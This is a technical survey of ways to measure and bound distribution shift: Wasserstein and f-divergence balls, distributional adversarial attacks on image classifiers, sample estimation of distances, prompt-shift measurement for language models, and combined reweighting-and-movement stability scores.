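At a given radius, the W_1 ball contains the W_2 ball, which contains the W_∞ ball. A model's worst-case error rises from W_∞ to W_1 because the evaluator allows more shifts, not because the model is less robust. If an attack must escape notice, a limit on the change to each input, as in W_∞, is the natural choice, since a person may look at any input. A limit on the average change makes more sense when the size of the change varies from record to record, as it might with a faulty sensor.

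The first methods for training neural networks against an average limit date from 2017. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the radius with a penalty. For each training record, their method searches for the altered record that maximizes

loss − γ · (Euclidean distance moved)²

and then updates the model on that altered record. This is the inner step of the dual formula for worst-case risk, with the penalty γ fixed in advance. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. The search for the worst input is NP-hard in general for networks built from ReLUs, the common activation function with a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative.

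The radius is found only afterwards, as the average squared distance the records moved. The dual formula with this γ also gives a certificate for any radius, apart from sampling error. A large γ keeps the moves short, so the method is well justified only for small shifts. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it matched or beat earlier defences against imperceptible attacks but did worse than they did against large ones. The certificate plots omit the sampling error, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too loose for security-critical use.

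Staib and Jegelka kept the radius fixed and let the attack divide it among the training images. As they raised p from 2 to 7, the amounts given to individual images clustered around the common value of 0.1, as the theory predicts. However, ordinary adversarial training, which applies one limit to every image, did best against attacks that also used a single limit. They suspect that their algorithm didn't find the true worst case, or that their models gave up some resistance to these attacks to withstand a stronger attacker.

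### Distributional attacks on trained networks

Until 2023, researchers who trained models against a limit on the average change to inputs still tested them with attacks that limit the change to each input. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack for the average limit, built from the gradient of the loss. For a small radius δ, the worst-case loss rises by about δ times an average of the gradient's size. In a W_∞ ball, the average is the ordinary mean, and every input moves by δ. In a W_2 ball, it is the root mean square, and each input moves in proportion to its own gradient.

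For example, if two records have gradients of sizes 1 and 3, moving both by δ raises the average loss by 2δ. The W_2 attack moves them by 0.45δ and 1.34δ, which also have a root mean square of δ, and raises the average loss by 2.24δ.

Bai and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. When the limit applied to each image separately, they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

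| Attack | Largest change, radius 8/255 | Euclidean distance, radius 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| W_∞, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W_2, maximizing cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W_2, maximizing DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W_2, maximizing rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, and DLR is based on how far the right class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. Every shift in the W_∞ ball is also in the W_2 ball, so the best W_2 attack can't leave accuracy higher than AutoAttack does, and the 79.00% is a sign of a weak attack. Cross-entropy and DLR keep rising after an image is misclassified, so attacks that maximize them waste part of the allowance on such images. The rectified loss is zero for every misclassified image, so changing one further while it stays misclassified doesn't raise the loss. Bai and colleagues also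 proposed two training methods but left testing them to later work. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) addresses training.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found much lower accuracies with a two-stage attack. The first stage searches for the nearest misclassified version of each image by repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly classified version and a misclassified one until the two are close to the decision boundary. A linear program then calculates how much of each image's probability to move within the overall allowance. For a CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% accuracy on unaltered images, and a radius of 8/255 measured by the largest change to any pixel value, they obtained the following accuracies.

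| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| W_∞, AutoAttack | 55.54% |
| W_2, attack of Bai and colleagues | 46.71% |
| W_2, the same attack with refined candidates and optimized probabilities | 31.42% |
| W_2, new search with optimized probabilities | 25.19% |
| W_1, new search with optimized probabilities | 12.89% |

The linear program may split an image's probability between several versions, but there is always an optimal solution that splits at most one image. The gain comes mostly from better candidates and from choosing which images to attack. At W_2, the new search produced the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks that Le and colleagues tested on three datasets. When the limit applied to each image separately, AutoAttack was still stronger on this network, reducing accuracy to 55.54% compared with 58.54% for the new search, but it took 104 minutes instead of 4. All these accuracies are upper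 bounds on the worst-case accuracy, since a better search could lower them further.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Le and colleagues also prove that cross-entropy can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose that a test set contains only one of ten classes, and that each model gives the same scores to every input, so moving the inputs doesn't change the scores. Model A gives all ten classes almost equal scores, with the correct class slightly higher than the rest. It is always right, but its cross-entropy is just under ln 10, or 2.30. Model B scores one wrong class slightly higher than the correct one and gives the other eight much lower scores. It is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is just above ln 2, or 0.69. The worst-case cross-entropy over a Wasserstein ball of any radius is therefore lower for model B.

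According to their theorem, a loss always preserves the order of the worst-case error rates only if it is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant for each label. This excludes cross-entropy, DLR and the hinge loss. The theorem also holds at radius zero, so the loss causes the problem, and changing the distance would not fix it.

The proof relies on artificial models, but the problem can also occur with trained ones. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others and point to one of the eight that had higher accuracy under attack than the first network, but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, for W_1, W_2 and W_∞ alike. This example is not enough to estimate how often such reversals happen, but it gives evaluators reason to use cross-entropy only to search for bad inputs, and to report the error rate on the inputs they find.

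### Changes that are far away in pixels

Pixel distance works for adversarial examples because they change every pixel very little. It works badly for changes in position. For example, if a black 32 by 32 greyscale image has a white vertical line, one pixel wide, from top to bottom, moving the line one pixel sideways turns 32 pixels from white to black and another 32 from black to white.

| Change to the image | Euclidean distance |
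|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 8/255 | 1.0 |
| The line disappears | 5.7 |
| The line turns by 90 degrees | 7.9 |
| The line moves sideways by one pixel | 8.0 |

Deleting the line is a smaller change than moving it by one pixel. If d is instead the largest change in any pixel, the last three changes all have a distance of 1, the maximum. The distance between whole datasets can still be small. For example, if half of the lines are vertical and half are horizontal, rotating every image by 90 degrees leaves the distribution unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance is zero.

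A new background causes a similar problem. In Arjovsky's example of cows on grass and on beaches, the training pictures come from two places, where 80% and 90% of the cows stand on grass. Suppose the share on grass falls from 90% to 10% and the rest stand on beaches. If the training data already include beach pictures, this is a reweighting, with a KL of about 1.8. To estimate W_1, suppose the background fills two thirds of a CIFAR-sized image and sand differs from grass by 0.3 in each colour value. A beach picture is then 13.6 from the matching grass picture in Euclidean distance, and moving 80% of the probability that far gives a W_1 of 10.9.

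An evaluator could choose a radius of 10.9 to include this shift, but the ball would then contain much worse ones. If the cow fills the remaining third of the picture and also differs from grass by 0.3 in each value, painting grass over it moves the picture by only 9.6. The ball therefore contains a distribution in which every cow has disappeared but every picture is still labeled "cow", and even a perfect cow detector would fail on it.

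Arjovsky's regression example shows the same difficulty with a changed correlation. The task is to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is a standard normal variable, Y is X₁ plus standard normal noise, and X₂ is β times Y plus separate standard normal noise. Arjovsky uses training data with β at 10 and 20, and test data in which β can take any value, such as −200. The table below starts from β = 10 alone and compares the best linear predictor from both features with the predictor that returns X₁. W_2 uses the Euclidean distance between the features and doesn't allow Y to change.

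| New β | KL from β = 10 | W_2 from β = 10 | Squared error using both features | Squared error using X₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 14.1 | 1.95 | 1 |
| −10 | 400 | 28.3 | 7.9 | 1 |
| −200 | 44,100 | 297 | 865 | 1 |

Both KL and W_2 are large here, although nothing has changed for a predictor that uses only X₁. (The distribution of X₂ on its own is the same at β = 10 and β = −10, so comparing the features one at a time would miss that change entirely.)

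An evaluator can make such changes small by choosing a different ground cost. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that for many linear models, training against a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the model's weights. The ground cost determines the form of the penalty, and lowering the ground cost of moving a feature increases the penalty on its weight. If the ground cost of moving X₂ is zero, only predictors that ignore X₂ have a finite worst-case squared error. This is the right outcome, but the evaluator had to know beforehand that X₂ was unreliable. Arjovsky gets this information by comparing the two sets of training data, since X₂'s relation to Y differs between them and X₁'s doesn't.

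If the transformation is known, the ground cost can be designed for it. For rotations, the cost between two images could be the angle of the rotation that maps one to the other, or infinite if no rotation does. Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for changes outside a small region of an image, which models an attacker who can alter only that region. These costs work only for changes that the evaluator can describe in advance, which is hard to do for a new background.

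### Distances in learned embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an input, usually in one of its later layers. If the ground cost is the distance between embeddings, a cow on a beach could be close to a cow on grass, and an empty field far from both. This depends on what the network has learned. A network that recognizes cows by their green background would place a cow on a beach near a camel on sand, so the distance would have the same flaw that the evaluation is meant to detect.

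The risk is greatest when the embedding comes from the model under evaluation. In the two-class example, the threshold lies 0.01 from each class, and a W_∞ ball of radius 0.02 gives a worst-case error of 100%. Suppose the model first multiplies its input by 100 and uses the result as its embedding. Its predictions don't change, but each class is now one unit from the threshold in the embedding, so a ball of radius 0.02 gives a worst-case error of 0%. The same can happen with images when a network is so sensitive that a tiny change in the pixels greatly changes the embedding. An adversarial example made by such a change is then far from the original image in the embedding and falls outside a small ball.

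If all the models in a comparison are scored using the same fixed embedding from a separate network, rescaling a model's own features can't improve its score. The embedding may still miss the same differences between inputs that the models miss, especially if the networks were trained on similar data. When the embedding maps two different inputs to the same point, moving one to the other adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance, however much the difference matters.

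Training an embedding to make the distance small can remove information needed for prediction. Arjovsky describes domain adaptation methods for finding features with the same distribution in the training and test data. In a variant of the regression example, the average of X₁ also changes, much as the proportion of cows might. Any feature that preserves the information in X₁ then also changes in distribution, so requiring exactly equal distributions leaves only a constant feature. A constant embedding makes the Wasserstein distance between any two sets of inputs zero, but it is useless for prediction.

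Before relying on an embedding, an evaluator can test it on changes whose meaning is known. For example, a picture of a cow on grass should be closer to a picture of the same cow on a beach than to one of the same field without the cow. Passing the test is evidence only about the kinds of change it includes.

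## How are the distances measured from samples?

An evaluator usually has one sample from P and one from Q, but doesn't know either distribution exactly. The simplest approach, plug-in estimation, applies the formulas directly to the two empirical distributions. This fails for f-divergences when the data are finely measured, because two samples share almost no records even if they come from the same population. KL is then infinite and total variation is at or near 1, whether or not anything has shifted. Wasserstein distance stays finite between such samples (Weed and Bach, 2017, *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*), but with many features its value can be mostly sampling error.

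### Repairs for f-divergences

The usual fix is to sort the records into bins and compare the share of each sample in each bin. Merging inputs can't raise an f-divergence, so the binned value may be too low. If the hospital's readings go into bins 10 units wide, starting at 90, the old readings of 90, 100, 110 and 120 fall into the same four bins as the new device's 95, 105, 115 and 125, with the same shares. Every binned f-divergence is then zero, although none of the new device's readings match the old ones. If the device adds 10 instead of 5, the reading of 130 needs a fifth bin and KL is infinite again. Putting all readings of 120 or more in one top bin brings KL down to 0.57, but a reading of 600 would then count the same as one of 130.

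*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu et al., 2022) analyses how many bins to use. For divergences with a finite maximum, such as Jensen–Shannon, the sampling error with k bins and n records is at most about √(k/n), ignoring logarithms, and the best set of bins loses at most about 1/k. Balancing the two errors gives k proportional to n^(1/3), or roughly 10 bins for a thousand records and 100 for a million. But the best bins group inputs by their density ratio, which is unknown, so ordinary clusters may lose more. For KL, no estimator has a finite worst-case squared error, even with a fixed number of bins.

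Smoothing adds a small constant, often ½, to the count in every bin so that none is empty. This makes sense if a bin is empty only because the sample is small, and in simulations by Pillutla and colleagues it helped most when there were nearly as many bins as records. If the bin is empty because P can't produce those inputs, smoothing replaces an infinite KL with a number that depends on the sample size. Suppose the reference records are spread evenly over nine bins, the tenth bin is empty, and Q puts 1% of its probability there. Adding ½ to each reference count then gives different KLs for the same shift, 0.021 with a thousand reference records and 0.089 with a million.

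A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart can estimate the density ratio without bins. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives a record probability s of coming from Q, the estimated ratio q/p is s/(1 − s). *Adversarial Support Alignment* (Tong, Garipov and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each density stays between two positive limits on its support, an ideal classifier outputs exactly 0 or 1 only on inputs that one of the distributions can't produce. A standard network never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its estimate of KL is always finite. On new inputs, an output of 0.99 contributes ln 99, or 4.6, and an output of 0.9999 contributes 9.2. The estimate for a real support shift therefore depends on how close to 1 the trained network's outputs are on those inputs.

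Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, so it can't exceed a fixed maximum under a support shift. But two samples of continuous data that share no records would reach that maximum even without a shift, so estimating the divergence also requires bins or a classifier.

A recent alternative for a single continuous feature, introduced in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (Stein and de Frutos, 2026), uses ranks. It draws K values from P and counts how many lie at or below a value drawn from Q. If P and Q match, every count from 0 to K is equally likely, so the f-divergence between the distribution of counts and the uniform distribution measures the shift. When computed from the exact distribution of counts, this measure never exceeds the true divergence and never decreases as K grows. For a given K, it reaches its maximum when every value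 from Q lies above all the values from P. The count is then always K, and the rank-based KL is ln(K + 1), or 4.6 for K = 100, regardless of the size of the gap.

### Why Wasserstein distance needs so many records

The plug-in Wasserstein distance is finite without correction, but it approaches the true distance slowly when there are many features. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the expected W_1 between a distribution in d dimensions and a sample of n records from it. If the distribution's tails aren't too heavy, this expected distance shrinks like n^(−1/2) for d = 1, at most a logarithmic factor more slowly for d = 2, and like n^(−1/d) for d of 3 or more.

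The rate n^(−1/d) comes from the gaps between records. If a unit cube in d dimensions is divided into n equal small cubes, each has sides of length n^(−1/d). When n records fall uniformly at random in the unit cube, about 37% of the small cubes stay empty. The probability in an empty cube has to move a distance comparable to the cube's side to reach a record. Weed and Bach show that even n perfectly placed points would not improve the rate for data with a density.

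The following table shows the rates for uniform data, leaving out constant factors.

| Records | d = 2 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.93 |
| 1 million | 0.0037 | 0.87 |
| 1 billion | 0.00014 | 0.81 |

Halving the error takes a little over four times as many records in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions it takes 2^100 times as many, or about 10^30.

For example, take two samples of a thousand records each, both drawn uniformly from the 100-dimensional unit cube. A record's nearest neighbour in the other sample is about 3.3 away, while a randomly chosen record is about 4.1 away. No coupling can pair records more closely than nearest neighbours, so the measured W_1 is at least about 3.3, although the true distance is zero. With a million records in each sample, the nearest neighbour is still about 2.9 away. By comparison, shifting every feature by 0.1 gives a true W_1 of only 1.

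The error often shrinks faster than this on real data, because the features depend on one another. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. If inputs are scaled so that no two are more than 1 apart, and the data lie within 0.01 of a suitable five-dimensional set, the error shrinks like n^(−1/5) up to about 41 million records. The error also shrinks quickly for tightly clustered data, until the sample is large enough for the detail inside the clusters to matter.

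### Faster versions of the distance

An evaluator can reduce the dimension of the data, for example by keeping only the directions in which the reference data vary most. The estimated distance then converges faster, but a shift in a discarded direction goes undetected. New inputs are especially likely to be missed, since they may differ from the old ones in a feature that used to be constant.

Sliced Wasserstein distance projects the data onto many random directions, computes the distance along each one by sorting, and averages the results. In the 100-dimensional cube, the shift of length 1 has a sliced W_1 of only about 0.08, because the shift has a small component along a typical random direction. But two unshifted samples of a thousand records have a sliced W_1 of about 0.017, so the shift is still easy to detect. However, because projection can only shorten distances, a small sliced distance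 doesn't guarantee a small W_1, and so it can't replace W_1 in a bound on the change in a model's loss.

Slicing an f-divergence can also make a support shift look like a change in frequencies. For uniform distributions on two parallel line segments of length 1 that lie 0.1 apart, total variation is 1. Their one-dimensional projections overlap in most directions, so the average total variation over all directions is only 0.21.

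Entropic versions of Wasserstein distance, also called Sinkhorn divergences, add a penalty that spreads each record's probability over many partners. According to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018), the error then shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, but with a constant that grows as the penalty falls and the result approaches ordinary Wasserstein distance. A larger penalty therefore makes the estimate more accurate but moves the measure away from Wasserstein distance and toward maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under the two distributions.

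The penalty also makes the transport cost from a distribution to itself positive. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) corrects for this by doubling the cost between the two samples and subtracting each sample's cost to itself. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) finds that the corrected version can reach the same accuracy with a larger penalty. Two separate samples from the same population still differ after the correction.

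### A baseline without a shift

All these estimates are usually positive even when the distribution has not changed. With a thousand records in each sample and no shift, the estimated total variation averages about 0.05 over 10 equally likely bins and about 0.18 over 100. *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from the documentation of the monitoring tool NannyML, reports simulations in which Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances between unshifted samples rose with the number of categories and fell as the sample grew. With 200 categories, this noise hid a severe change in one category, but the largest difference in any category's share revealed it.

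A raw distance therefore needs a baseline. The evaluator can split one reference sample at random into two halves, compute the distance between them, and repeat this many times. The distance to the new data is evidence of a shift only if it exceeds nearly all of these values. Each half should be as large as the samples in the real comparison, because smaller samples give larger distances. The bins, embedding and penalty should also be the same. In *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) set their threshold similarly, by repeatedly comparing 80% of the training data with the remaining 20%.

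A test for shift that uses a baseline can work even when the measured distance is very inaccurate. Weed and Bach show that the measured Wasserstein distance varies little around its average, so a small rise above the baseline can be statistically significant. But the evaluator still can't infer the size of the shift from the raw value.

### Shifts in the prompts of language models

Text has no obvious bins, and two samples of prompts rarely have many prompts in common. Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to compare machine-written text with human text. It embeds each text and clusters the embeddings of both samples together, so that each cluster serves as a bin. It then compares each sample's cluster shares with mixtures of both samples' shares, ranging from nearly all P to nearly all Q. Each mixture gives two KL values, x for P and y for Q, which define a point (e^(−cx), e^(−cy)), where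 c is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve these points trace, and it equals 1 when the two samples have identical cluster shares.

The clusters and mixtures keep the KL values finite, but they can hide new inputs. A new kind of prompt may fall into an existing cluster and leave the score unchanged. If it forms its own cluster, the score falls by the same amount however far that cluster is from the others. Two samples with no cluster in common score 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.004 for c = 5, so scores are comparable only for the same c.

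In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied MAUVE and three other measures to WildChat, a collection of real prompts to OpenAI's models. They built 192 pairs of training and test data that differed in time, user group or region. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models, and compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle" model whose training data included prompts from the test setting. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and the 81 models lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

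| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |

Lower values mean a larger shift for all three measures shown. Δ-score uses embeddings to measure how typical the new prompts are of the old ones, and BLEU counts the word sequences they share. The fourth measure, perplexity, reflects how poorly a model predicts the new prompts. It stayed close to its random baseline, perhaps because the models had already been pretrained on so much text.

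As the time gap between training and test prompts grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. Seegmiller and Preum also report that shift and loss were often correlated within the other two groups of settings. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE score of 0.54 and lost 77% of comparisons, below the average for regions.

All four measures showed the largest shift between regions, which also had the highest loss rate. But every measure showed a smaller shift between user groups than over time, even though the loss rate for user groups was about twice that for time and almost the same as for regions. The study's design may partly explain this. For time, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, including the earlier months that the other model had learned from, while for user groups and regions it trained only on the target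 group. The study also lacks a baseline loss rate from two models trained on random samples of the same prompts. The results for time were close to a draw, with 44% losses and 37% wins, so the 73% average loss rate comes mostly from user groups and regions.

The study didn't include a Wasserstein distance, so it can't show whether one would have done better. In tests on machine-written text, Pillutla and colleagues found that scores based on different f-divergences ranked the systems identically, while some transport-based versions missed expected trends. The choice of embedding mattered much more than the choice of f-divergence.

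### Measuring only what is new

Sometimes only new inputs matter, for example when the evaluator can correct changed frequencies by reweighting. Tong and colleagues define a measure that is unaffected by frequencies unless they fall to zero. It is the average distance from Q's inputs to the support of P, plus the average distance from P's inputs to the support of Q. The sum is zero exactly when the supports are the same.

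An evaluator who cares only about new inputs can use the first of these averages alone. For the hospital's readings, this average is 0 when the population ages and 5 when the new device adds 5. When the device adds 10, the average is 1, because 90% of the new readings coincide with old ones and the rest lie 10 away. W_1 is 10 for the same shift, because it also accounts for the share of readings at each value.

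Tong and colleagues show that their measure is a limiting case of Wasserstein distance. They allow the probability moved to an input to exceed that input's own probability by up to a set factor. As this factor grows, frequencies matter less, and in the limit only the supports matter.

With samples, the distance to the support becomes the distance to the nearest record. In the 100-dimensional cube this is about 3.3 even without any shift, so a support measure needs a baseline too. Small batches caused a related problem when Tong and colleagues aligned supports in training. The method pushed every pair of batches to match, which came closer to matching the full distributions than only their supports. The researchers reduced the problem by also comparing each batch with up to a thousand stored earlier outputs.

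Errors in the reference data can also hide a support shift. If one old reading of 600 is a typing mistake, every later reading of 600 has a distance of zero from the old sample.

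## Can one criterion cover both new inputs and changed frequencies?

In the hospital example, KL balls exclude the shift caused by the new device, and Wasserstein balls with fixed labels exclude the one caused by the ageing population. Blanchet and colleagues cover both by allowing a shift to move records and change their weights, and they measure its size by adding a penalty for each.

The evaluator also reverses the worst-case question by fixing a level of risk and looking for the smallest shift that reaches it, rather than fixing a radius and looking for the highest risk inside the ball. The size of this smallest shift is the model's stability score, so a higher score is better.

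### Moving and reweighting in one cost

Each record in the evaluation set becomes a pair (z, w), where z is the data point and w its weight, which starts at 1. A shift may change either part, as long as the average weight stays 1. Turning (z, 1) into (z′, w) costs

θ₁ · w · d(z, z′) + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1)

Here d is the squared Euclidean distance between two inputs, and it is infinite if the labels differ. Averaged over all records, the first term is θ₁ times the mean squared distance moved, counting each record by its new weight. The second is θ₂ times the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones. (Replacing the last bracket with (w − 1)² gives chi-square instead.)

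If θ₁ is infinite, no record can move and the score measures only reweighting, as two earlier criteria did. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change and the score measures only movement. If both are finite, both hospital shifts have a finite cost. Suppose the model's only input is the reading, divided by its standard deviation under P, which is 10. The ageing then has a cost of at most 0.46 · θ₂, and the device that adds 5 has a cost of at most 0.25 · θ₁. A device that adds 500 moves every reading by 50 units, at a cost of about 2,500 · θ₁, so the cost is very large for distant new inputs and has no upper limit.

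For example, we can look for the smallest shift that raises the crude model's error rate from 20% to 60%. The model flags readings above 104 and already misclassifies record C. Record B has to rise by 4 points to be misclassified, record A has to rise by 14, and record D has to fall by 16.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Cheapest way to reach a 60% error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ∞ | All of B and a quarter of A cross the threshold | 0.049 |
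| ∞ | 0.2 | C's share rises from 20% to 60% | 0.076 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | B crosses the threshold, B's share rises from 30% to 34%, and C's rises from 20% to 26% | 0.030 |

In the last row, the shift no longer needs to move A a long way or to put most of the probability on C.

The dual formula combines the separate KL and Wasserstein duals:

score = the supremum over h ≥ 0 of [h · threshold − θ₂ · ln(average of e^(m/θ₂) under P)]

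For each record z, m is the maximum of h · loss(z′) − θ₁ · d(z, z′) over all z′. The worst distribution moves each record to its maximizing z′ and weights it in proportion to e^(m/θ₂). In the last row of the table, the best h is about 0.2, so m is about 0.20 for C, 0.14 for B and zero for A and D. Records A and D stay where they are and lose weight.

The outer problem has only one unknown, h, but finding the best z′ for a neural network is as hard as finding an adversarial example. Blanchet and colleagues search for it with gradient ascent. If the search is weak, m is too small and the model looks more stable than it is.

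### Results on income data

In the main experiments, from 2024, Blanchet and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used census survey data from California, with 2,000 people for training and another 2,000 for evaluation. Each network's score was the smallest shift that raised its average cross-entropy to 3.0.

They compared ordinary training with two robust methods: the adversarial training of Sinha and colleagues, which moves each training record to a harder nearby point, and tilted training, which gives more weight to records with a high loss. Both were more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when the criterion put a small penalty on moving points, and tilted training did better when it put a small penalty on reweighting. The pattern was similar on data about public health insurance and on records of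 6,882 Covid patients in Brazil.

This shows that the score picks up the differences it should, but the result isn't surprising, since each robust method trains against much the same change that one end of the criterion tests. The threshold, a cross-entropy of 3.0, is also extreme. A model would score 3.0 if it always gave the right answer a probability of 5%, and 0.69 if it always gave it 50%. The ranking could be different at a milder threshold.

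Blanchet and colleagues varied the balance between θ₁ and θ₂ while keeping 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ at 5, but they give no rule for choosing that balance, even though it determines which robust method performs best. The effect of a given balance also depends on the data's units. If the hospital's readings stay in their original units, every squared distance is 100 times larger. With θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.4, the smallest shift that produces a 60% error rate is then pure reweighting, and the score rises from 0.030 to 0.153.

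The study also doesn't show that the worst distribution is realistic. In a toy example with 200 points in two classes, reweighting alone put heavy weight on a few points near the boundary, and movement alone moved many points a long way. Allowing both gave moderate changes of each kind, which Blanchet and colleagues consider more reasonable. That seems right, but they didn't compare the result with a real shift.

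A variant of the score measures how sensitive a model is to one feature by allowing only that feature to move. On the income data, with an error threshold of 40%, both a neural network and a logistic regression were notably sensitive to the indicator for American Indian race. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training raised worst-group accuracy more when it moved only this indicator than when it moved all the racial features.

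The sensitivity score was useful here as a warning, but it doesn't measure fairness. A model that ignores race entirely would be as stable as possible to changes in the racial features, and could still be less accurate for one group. The worst distribution is also hard to interpret. The race indicator should be 0 or 1, but squared distance penalizes a move to 0.3 less than a full change, so the worst distribution can include values that no real person has.

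### Limiting the slope of the test functions

KL becomes infinite under a support shift because its test functions can give new inputs arbitrarily high scores. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020) keeps the test-function formula of an f-divergence but allows only functions from a chosen class Γ. If Γ contains the functions with a slope of at most L, the KL version is

the supremum over g in Γ of [average of g under Q − ln(average of e^g under P)]

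By duality, this equals the minimum of KL(R‖P) + L · W₁(R, Q) over all distributions R. The first term measures the reweighting of P into R, and the second measures the movement of R onto Q. The stability score also combines reweighting and movement, but it penalizes movement by θ₁ times the squared distance rather than L times the distance.

The following table uses the hospital's readings alone, in their original units, with L = 0.1.

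| Shift | KL | 0.1 × W₁ | KL with limited slope | Total variation with limited slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population ages | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Device adds 5 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Device adds 500 | ∞ | 50 | 49 | 1 |

The ageing keeps its full KL divergence because the best test function for it already has a slope below 0.1. For the device changes, the slope limit makes the value finite, and each new input adds to it roughly in proportion to its distance from the existing inputs. With total variation in place of KL, the test functions must also stay between 0 and 1, so a new input's contribution stops growing once it is 10 points away.

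Pinto and Birmpa state that the KL version never exceeds KL or L · W₁, is close to L · W₁ for small L, and approaches KL as L grows. Their own theorems concern the best test function as L grows, including the case where two discrete distributions have no inputs in common. They suggest training generative models with a small L first and a larger one later, but say the efficiency of such a schedule needs further analysis. An evaluator who uses this divergence for a shift model has to choose L, which raises the same difficulty as choosing θ₁ and θ₂.

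### Small moves for all records, large moves for a few

Lévy–Prokhorov balls have two parameters with a more direct meaning. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ball through couplings. A distribution Q belongs to the ball if some coupling of Q with the distribution at the center puts at most a share ρ of the probability on pairs more than ε apart. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a shift in two steps, in which every record may first move by up to ε and then up to a share ρ of the probability may move anywhere. The ball reduces to a W_∞ ball when ρ is zero and to a total variation ball when ε is zero.

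A new input within ε of an old one therefore uses none of the allowance ρ. An input farther away uses ρ in proportion to its probability, regardless of the distance. Suppose the new device raises 99% of the readings by 5 and prints 600 for the other 1%. The ball with ε = 5 and ρ = 0.01 contains this shift. W₁ would be about 10, and the 1% would account for half of it.

If the model gets some input wrong, its worst-case error is the share of records that are already wrong or can become wrong by moving up to ε, plus ρ, capped at 100%. For the model with four correct answers, ε = 0.15 and ρ = 0.075 give 25% + 7.5% = 32.5%. The two parameters again act separately in conformal prediction. For 90% coverage with ρ = 0.03, one takes the 93% quantile of the calibration errors and adds ε, which here is the limit on small changes in an error. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same rule for safe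 planning.

Lévy–Prokhorov balls handle new inputs better than changed frequencies. To include the ageing population, ρ has to be 0.4 for any ε below 10, and the ball then lets 40% of the probability move anywhere, not just to records that already exist. With ε = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the ball contains both hospital shifts, but the crude model's worst-case error is 90%. Its actual error is 30% after the ageing, 50% after the device change, and 50% if both happen together. These balls are therefore better suited to small errors everywhere plus a few gross ones than to a large change in the population.

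### Smoothed balls and the reference measure

The entropic penalty that makes Wasserstein distance easier to estimate can also define a ball of distributions. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) adds a penalty to the transport cost, equal to η times the KL divergence of the coupling from P × ν. The parameter η sets the strength of the penalty, and ν is a reference measure the user chooses, such as a wide Gaussian.

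The motive for using a Sinkhorn ball is the form of its worst-case distribution. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around n records is known to have a worst-case distribution with at most n + 1 points, and *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for finding one. Wang and colleagues object that real data often come from a continuous distribution, so preparing for a few isolated points may be too cautious. The worst-case distribution in a Sinkhorn ball instead spreads each record's probability over a region, with more where the loss is high and the distance from the record is short. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) computes this distribution directly, so users can draw stress-test scenarios from it.

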